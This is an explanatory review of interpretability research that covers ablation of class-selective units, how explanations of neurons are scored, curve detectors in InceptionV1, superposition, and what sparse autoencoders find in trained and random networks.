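Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides the damage to individual classes. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, they removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. A 50-point loss in one class out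 of 365 lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.14 points when every class has the same number of test images.

More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the losses, because some classes will do worse by chance. But with 200 test images per class, chance can't explain losses of 23 or 50 points, and the damaged classes matched what the units' top images showed. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but found that it predicts the largest loss in a single class well, so the two studies are compatible.

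These losses show that the network uses the bed unit when it recognises bedrooms, but not that the unit is an accurate bed detector. Gale and colleagues argue that a unit can matter most for one class while responding to a feature only weakly correlated with that class. The absence of a loss is also hard to interpret, because if two units carry the same information, removing either one may do little harm even though the network uses both.

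*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that ablation can only show how selective units affect a network after training, not whether the network needed to learn them. It also cites Ukita (2018), who studied units more like corner detectors and found that removing those highly selective for orientation reduced accuracy more than removing less selective ones. This suggests that image classifiers do rely on some units that respond to simple visual features.

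### Scoring an explanation of a unit

Many researchers now use language models to write a short explanation of each unit, and then need a score for how well it fits. A good score has to measure both whether the inputs that activate the unit fit the explanation and whether the inputs that fit the explanation activate the unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates this with a unit that responds to pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" does as well as "pet" on the first measure, because all the pets are animals, and "dog" does as well as "pet" on the second, because both dogs activate the unit.

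The study's two tests generalise this example. One removes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases. A score based only on the most activating inputs never fell when the concept became too broad, whereas the correlation across all inputs fell more than 99% of the time in both tests. But when half the sample came from the most activating inputs, the correlation fell only 60% of the time when labels were added. A common way of scoring explanations for language models uses such a sample.

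Scoring the whole activation range with human raters is expensive, because most concepts are rare and a small random sample may contain no examples. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used another model to estimate where the concept appears, and showed raters more of the images that were likely to affect the correlation. They then weighted the answers to correct for the uneven sampling. This required about 30 times fewer ratings than random sampling. The estimated cost of their study fell from $108,000 to $720 when they also used a better way of combining raters' answers.

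For units in language models, another language model usually rates the explanations. In simulation, it reads the explanation and predicts the unit's activation on every token (a word or piece of a word), and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, it decides whether a passage contains what the explanation describes. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the explanation. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced five scoring methods that take less compute than simulation, including one that judges explanations by the effect of changing the unit's activation.

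These scores can be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing tests for directions that a sparse autoencoder found in the small language model GPT-2. Passages that activated the direction had an average of 1.9 marked tokens, and the others had 3.6. A rule that was given the number of marks in the inactive passages, and only counted marks, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models that read the explanations were right 83.8% of the time.

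A high score alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good. Chen recommends reporting it beside the best score that a rule can get without the explanation. On ordinary passages cut at random places, one scoring model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations when the model was given the correct explanation, and at 0.013 when it was given another direction's explanation. That gap is much better evidence that the explanation was informative. Chen's results don't prove that the language models were counting marks, and removing the cue left one model's score unchanged. They also don't show that published rankings of explanations are wrong.

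*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines performed about as well as a fully trained sparse autoencoder on four common measures, so an explanation can score well even when training hasn't found a meaningful direction. The random directions in the BERT study led to much the same conclusion.

Counterexamples make the tests harder to pass. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that automatic explanations tend to be too broad, and tested them on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the direction being explained. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, applied the idea to directions that supposedly represent reasoning. They inserted tokens associated with a direction into other text to check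 whether the tokens alone activate it, and used a language model to look for counterexamples.

An explanation can pass such tests and still fail to distinguish one direction from another. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) looked at 722 directions that experts had labelled in two language models and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 directions. McCann proposes comparing each direction with similar ones, using passages that activate one but not the other. If an explanation fits both directions equally well, a rater using it to judge which passages activate which direction will be right only about half the time. McCann has not yet tried this scoring method on machine-written explanations.

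*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines several of these precautions. A language model writes each explanation from up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quarter of the range of non-zero activations. A second model tests the explanation on up to 50 activating examples across that range and 50 random inactive ones. A harder test uses inactive examples that activate a similar direction. For a supposed corner unit, the equivalent would be to include photographs that activate it moderately, and to use images with only one arm of the corner as the inactive examples in the harder test.

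## Corner and curve units in InceptionV1

In 2020 a team at OpenAI published the most thorough study so far of units for simple shapes, which examined units that respond to curves in InceptionV1, a classifier of ImageNet photographs. The team studied the units' responses to photographs across the whole activation range, their responses to drawn shapes, and their weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduces the approach, which studies a network much as a biologist studies an organism and makes claims about small parts of it that an experiment could refute. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides of a talk by Olah, divides the work into understanding every unit correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them. The second step depends on the first, so wrongly labelling a unit a "corner detector", for example, would also distort the account of every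 unit connected to that unit.

### Corners among the first 1,056 units

The team first sorted all 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers into groups, using synthesised images, dataset examples and each unit's connections to the layers below and above it.

| Layer | Groups that respond to lines, angles and curves |
|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Oriented edges |
| conv2d1 | Oriented edges, with tolerance for small shifts and for swapping light and dark |
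| conv2d2 | Lines (about a quarter of the layer), corners, tiny curves, diverging lines, one tiny circle |
| mixed3a | Curves, triangles and other angles, small circles |
| mixed3b | Ten well-formed curve units, circles, spirals, S-shapes, boundaries between objects |

Corner units appear in the third layer, built from the same edges as the tiny curves beside them. This agrees with Zeiler and Fergus's description of corners in the second layer of their network, and it extends the 2007 finding to a network that learned from labels. InceptionV1's training included no sparsity penalty like the sparse DBN's, but its units output zero whenever their total input is negative, so many are off most of the time.

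The team observed that the shape units in conv2d2 still respond moderately to incomplete versions of their preferred shape. They also observed that later layers often seem to use the triangle and angle units of mixed3a simply to detect several edges at once, or combine them with many other units to find the convex outline of an object. The label "triangle" may therefore describe the input that such a unit prefers but not how later layers use it.

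The labels also vary in quality. The team spent months on some units and a few minutes on others, and regarded some groups as categories of convenience. Some units fitted no group. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes an unexpected group of fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other, apparently a cue for where a sharp object ends and a blurred background begins. The 2007 study's drawn bars, angles and arcs would not have revealed these units.

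### What activates a curve unit in photographs

Each of the ten curve units in mixed3b prefers curves at a different orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. The team chose them as a test case because most researchers accept that networks contain edge detectors, many doubt that they contain detectors for ears or faces, and curves lie between the two.

Activation maximisation produced a curve for these units every time, even when the search rewarded variety among the images. Nobody supplied the shape, unlike in the 2007 angle test. Olah and colleagues argue that this establishes a causal link between the curve and the unit's activation, because the search adds something to the image only if it raises the activation. The method does not show what else activates the unit less strongly, so the team used photographs to find out.

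They focused on one unit, 3b:379, and sampled random ImageNet images from every part of its range, including negative total inputs. These inputs all give an activation of zero, but they show how close the unit came to switching on.

| Total input to 3b:379 | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the synthesised one |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, too flat or at a slightly wrong orientation |
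| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

The average total input to 3b:379 is about −200, and the unit is on in about 11% of cases, so a typical photograph leaves it well below its threshold. The gradual change down the table is what we would expect from a unit that measures how well an image matches one curve. If the unit also responded to a second, unrelated feature, that feature should have appeared somewhere in the middle rows.

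One of the researchers then labelled more than 800 images without seeing the activations. The images came in equal numbers from successive bands of activation, so moderate responses had as much weight as strong ones. The four labels were curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image and curve in an opposing direction. The labels separated clearly by activation, with curves highest.

Many images that weakly activated the unit had been labelled "unrelated". To see why, the team split the unit's total input into contributions from each unit in the layer below, calculated by multiplying that unit's activation by its weight. They then visualised the largest contributions for each image, which revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed in many of the "unrelated" images. The team suggested that the unit was better than a person at spotting curves in these cases.

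That conclusion needs some caution because most of the large contributions come from earlier curve units. A picture of those contributions will therefore tend to contain a curve whenever 3b:379 is active, even when the earlier units responded to noise. A second person labelling the same images would have been a more independent check. The pictures are more convincing as evidence of which part of a photograph caused the activation. Many of the images that most activated the unit were of clocks, and the contributions came from the curved rim, which rules out the idea that the unit detects clocks.

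### How much the weak activations count

Sampling equally from each activation band hides how rare strong activations are. When the team weighted the labels by how often each activation level occurs in ImageNet, strong activations were too rare to see on the chart, and most of the images labelled as curves barely activated the unit or didn't activate it at all.

A small labelling error rate could produce this result. Suppose that in 10,000 images, one shows a curve and activates the unit strongly, while 9,000 don't activate it at all. If the labeller wrongly marks 1% of those 9,000 as curves, 90 images labelled as curves will have no activation, and only one will have a strong activation. But the unit could also miss many real curves, and we can't tell from the labels which explanation is right. The team gave no precision-recall curve for this reason.

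They instead proposed weighting each range of activations by its frequency multiplied by its size. If two images in a thousand give an activation of 500 and a hundred give 10, each group contributes 1,000 to the total. This roughly measures how much each range influences the next layer, which receives the activation multiplied by a weight. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output.

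Even for 3b:379, one of the best-studied units in any network, nearly half of the output came from images that a person had not labelled as containing its curve. Part of that is labelling error, but the rest matters to anyone who treats the unit's activation as a sign that a curve is present. The Monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet had the same kind of gap between its strongest and moderate activations, though most of 3b:379's moderate activations can at least be understood as near-misses.

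### Drawn curves and drawn angles

Clear curves are rare in photographs and aren't labelled with their radius or orientation, so the team also drew their own. They varied orientation and radius together and mapped each unit's response. The most effective drawings raised a unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour of a curve or filling it in made little difference.

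The maps also contained thin streaks, where a barely visible change in radius or orientation moved the activation by several standard deviations. The team took these as a sign that curve units are fragile. A test with widely spaced stimuli, such as the 2007 angle test, could miss them.

The team's drawings of angles provide the most useful comparison with the 2007 study. The map of 3b:379's responses to them showed two bands, one for each arm of the angle, where that arm ran along the unit's preferred curve. The response was highest where the bands met, at the angle that most resembled the curve. The peak response rose as the team gradually rounded the angle into an arc.

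This is much like the crossed stripes in the angle profiles of the monkey neurons and the network. A researcher who tested 3b:379 only with angles would find a preferred angle and two arms that each contribute, and might well mistake it for a corner unit. Some of the 17% of second-layer units that Lee and colleagues counted could be curve units of this kind, though probably not all, since some units still preferred angles in a second test that included arcs.

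Olah and colleagues report that the curve units do not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners, although a response that is weak compared with one of 24 standard deviations could still be higher than the response to most photographs. They found partial responses to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations, and explained them as a by-product of how the units detect curves, since a straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius.

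The team also tested whether the ten units detect the same thing at different orientations by rotating photographs that activated one of them. As that unit's activation faded, the unit with the next orientation activated, and so on around the circle. This pattern is harder to explain by a chance correlation with some object in the photographs, because a clock or a wheel would have to appear at every rotation. However, there were gaps in the orientations covered, including two wide ones where none of the ten units responded well.

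### Reading the weights and rebuilding the units

The 2007 weight pictures represented what a unit did using only first-layer filters. Olah and colleagues instead looked at how units they understood connect to each other. A curve unit in mixed3b receives input from a 5-by-5 grid of positions in mixed3a, which already contains cruder curve units. The weights from early curve units with the same orientation are positive along the curve and small or negative elsewhere, while the weights from those with the opposite orientation are negative along the curve. For curve units with other orientations, this arrangement is rotated to match.

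These weights explain the earlier results. A straight edge matches the curve along only part of its path, so it supplies only some of the positive input, and a curve in the opposite direction meets negative weights throughout. Like the 2007 drawings, though, this analysis leaves out a nonlinearity, because it multiplies two consecutive sets of weights together and ignores the rectifier between them. The team also did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

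The curve units' connections to later layers were also consistent with the label. The units they feed into include ones for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, which all need curves. Nobody could check the corner units in the 2007 network this way, because its second layer was the last.

As a final test in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used their explanation to build curve units, setting every weight by hand. On drawn curves, these units approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. An explanation that merely sounded right would probably have failed this test, because building a unit by hand requires specifying everything it needs. The result shows that the explanation is sufficient to reproduce the responses to drawn curves, but the learned units may also do other things on other inputs.

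Olah and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence doesn't rule out some rare second kind of stimulus that also activates the curve units. They point out that none of the arguments is specific to curves, so a researcher could apply the same tests to the corner units in conv2d2. That would take considerable time, since the team spent months on the curve units after expecting to need a week.

### Curves in other networks

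Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, and show examples from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 as well as InceptionV1. They write that a few simple features also recur in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. They call this evidence anecdotal. Two units in different networks can have highly correlated activations and still detect different things, such as a fur texture and a dog's body, so a proper comparison would require running the full set of tests on each network.

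Curve units occur in four consecutive layers of InceptionV1, and some are more selective than others. Those in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. This secondary response is gone by mixed3b. In the next layer, a unit that seemed to detect upward curves and two other, puzzling angles turned out to respond to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. Tests with drawn curves alone would have made it look like an unusual curve unit.

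### Units with several meanings

Many units in InceptionV1 have no single meaning, even on close inspection. One unit in a later layer responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Images synthesised to activate it show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared property. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic and regard them as a major obstacle. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

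Their explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. They found a unit in a middle layer that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such unit. It spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs, which looks almost deliberate.

Two units can represent three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane of the units' activations, 120 degrees from the other two. The next layer can measure the activations along each direction. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a rectifier sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the feature exactly. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear at half strength.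 The arrangement therefore causes little error as long as the features rarely occur together, as with cars and dogs.

Superposition can mislead anyone who looks only at a unit's top-activating examples, because those examples may all come from one of the unit's meanings. It also means that a feature may have no unit of its own, and a count of units, such as the 17% in the 2007 study, would then not include it.

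### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover such features. It takes a layer's activations, x, and rewrites them as

x ≈ x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction in the layer, and fᵢ(x) says how strongly that direction is active. The fᵢ are never negative. There are usually several times as many directions as units, and training chooses them to minimise

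‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

This is nearly the objective that Bowren and colleagues used for sparse coding, applied to a network's hidden activations. The penalty term, weighted by λ, includes the length of each direction so that the autoencoder can't reduce the penalty just by making the activations tiny and the directions very long. An autoencoder computes the fᵢ in a single pass, whereas sparse coding searches for them separately for each input.

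Suppose a feature turns on two units at 1 each. With one direction along each unit, the autoencoder needs a total activity of 2 to describe this pattern. With a single direction of length 1 pointing halfway between the two units, it needs √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the pattern equally well, so the penalty selects the single direction.

The same arithmetic is a reason to be careful about corners. Suppose one unit detects a horizontal edge and another a vertical edge, and the edges often meet. Using one direction for the pair again reduces the penalty from 2 to 1.41, so an autoencoder may well learn a corner direction even if nothing in the network combines the edges. The corner would then be a regularity of the photographs that the autoencoder found, just as sparse coding found corners on top of a fixed set of edge filters.

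### Curves that no single unit covers

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers that the OpenAI team had surveyed. Gorton sampled activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training image, favouring positions where the layer was strongly active. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many directions as there were units in the layer, or part of a layer, it was trained on. In mixed3b, Gorton used only the units with 5-by-5 filters, which include most of the curve units.

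Gorton cites the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues as a reason not to rely on the top-activating examples. Gorton samples images at random from ten equal intervals between zero and each direction's highest activation, then repeats the OpenAI team's test with drawn curves.

Some of the directions closely matched the known curve units. Others responded to curves at orientations between those of the known units. Information about these curves was spread over several units, so examining units one at a time would have suggested that this part of the network barely detected them. The 2007 angle test has the same limitation because it also measured only single units.

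Other directions separated the meanings of mixed units. The OpenAI team could not place one conv2d1 unit in any group. The autoencoder split it into directions for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and edges. It also split a mixed3b boundary unit with a preference for fur into one direction for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur.

The most closely examined case is unit 3b:359, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three directions, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ increased, the double-curve direction's highest activation fell, while the two single-curve directions' highest activations rose.

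This trend supports the idea that the unit combines two separate features. If the two curves seldom appear together, representing one of them as "double curve" plus a correction takes more activity than giving it its own direction, so a stronger penalty should remove the double-curve direction. But the result also shows that the decomposition depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the paper a very early report. It gives examples rather than a systematic count, and it does not test whether later layers use the new curve directions. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, has since extended the method to later layers and found similar features grouped in the same branch of the network.

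### A corner direction in a vision transformer

Most recent work of this kind is on vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of square patches and process each as a separate list of numbers. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to image encoders such as DINOv2, to models that combine images with text, and to image generators, where the directions can also steer the output. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) discusses corners the most, and covers every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labels.

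Its autoencoders keep the k most active directions for each patch and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty term. The K-means model of Hu and colleagues similarly turned on a fixed number of clusters. The researchers labelled about 6,600 directions by hand. In a blind comparison, both they and 16 people from outside the field rated the directions as clearer than single units in every layer. However, the displays featured the image, patch and class with the highest activation, so the ratings give little evidence about moderate activations.

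One direction in the first layer of the labelled transformer detects L-shaped corners only when they fall inside one patch of the grid, so it does not generalise across positions. Convolutional networks avoid much of this problem. The 2007 study did not test whether its own units generalise across positions.

The match was closer for curves than for corners. Directions in the second layer each responded to drawn curves at one particular angle, and together they covered the whole circle, as in InceptionV1. This is good evidence that curve detection does not depend on convolution.

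The researchers also tested whether their directions affect the model's decisions. They kept only the directions that seemed most important for a class and measured how much of the model's preference for that class remained, averaged over selections of different sizes. For the labelled transformer, 94.1% remained, compared with 61.4% when they applied the same procedure to single units and 30.2% for randomly chosen directions. The test covers whole sets of directions on 1,500 images, so it does not show that the corner direction in particular has any effect.

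### Autoencoders on networks with random weights

An autoencoder can find clear directions in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made several versions of each model with random weights. In one, they replaced every set of weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They trained an autoencoder on each version, had a language model explain 100 random directions from each autoencoder, and scored the explanations by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

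In many settings, random networks scored close to trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the largest. A further control gave the trained model a fresh random input for every token, so no word had a consistent meaning. Scores in this control were near chance, which shows that the scoring method does not give everything a high score.

A random network preserves the structure of its input. If the same word always enters as the same list of numbers, fixed random weights will turn it into a similar pattern each time, and an autoencoder can give that pattern a direction. The top examples for that direction will all contain the word, and the explanation will be correct. Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated each direction. In trained models, the directions became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in random models they stayed simple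 at every depth. They suggest that random networks either preserve sparse structure already in the data or add to it, but do not determine which.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares the directions themselves and reports only slight similarity between a random model's directions and those of the trained original. Two separate sets from the trained model were more similar to each other. Models can therefore have similar scores even when their directions differ. The result also varies with the data. Heap and colleagues cite an experiment on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

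*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests baselines that randomise part of the autoencoder instead of the network. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. On an artificial dataset with known true features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of these features while explaining about 71% of the variation.

Top-activating images that all contain corners don't show that the network learned to detect corners. Corners are common in photographs, and a fixed set of random filters may preserve enough of the image for an autoencoder to recover them. The K-means directions that Klindt and colleagues found in untrained image networks also support this interpretation.

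Gorton does not report the most direct control for this result, which would be to train the same autoencoder on an InceptionV1 with random weights and run the drawn-curve test on its directions. This control matters much less for the ten original curve units, because nobody expects random weights to trace out a curve, inhibit the response to the reverse curve and rotate from unit to unit. Their weights are therefore stronger evidence of learning than any collection of images. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, apply a similar principle to language models. They interpret directions from weights alone, then disable some of them to test the interpretation. They argue that activation patterns don't show the role a direction plays in the computation.

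### Whether the same directions come back

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trains autoencoders on the same activations, varying only the random starting weights, then pairs up the directions from two runs as closely as possible. Many directions have no counterpart in the other run. These unmatched directions are often quite interpretable, so a direction with a clear meaning may not reappear in another run, and a single run probably misses others that are just as clear.

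In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each direction is to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable directions contributed most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. Removing unstable directions, which mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the input, made little difference. In an artificial example with known features, different runs found the same subspace (the same set of possible combinations of directions) but divided it into different individual directions.

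The curve detectors found could differ from run to run because orientation varies continuously. One run might place directions at 10 and 50 degrees and another at 30 and 70, and both would describe the same curves about equally well. The layer's ability to represent curves at every orientation would be a property of the network, but the number of curve detectors and their exact angles would depend on the run. The same may be true of angles between lines, in which case there is no single correct count of the corner features in a layer.
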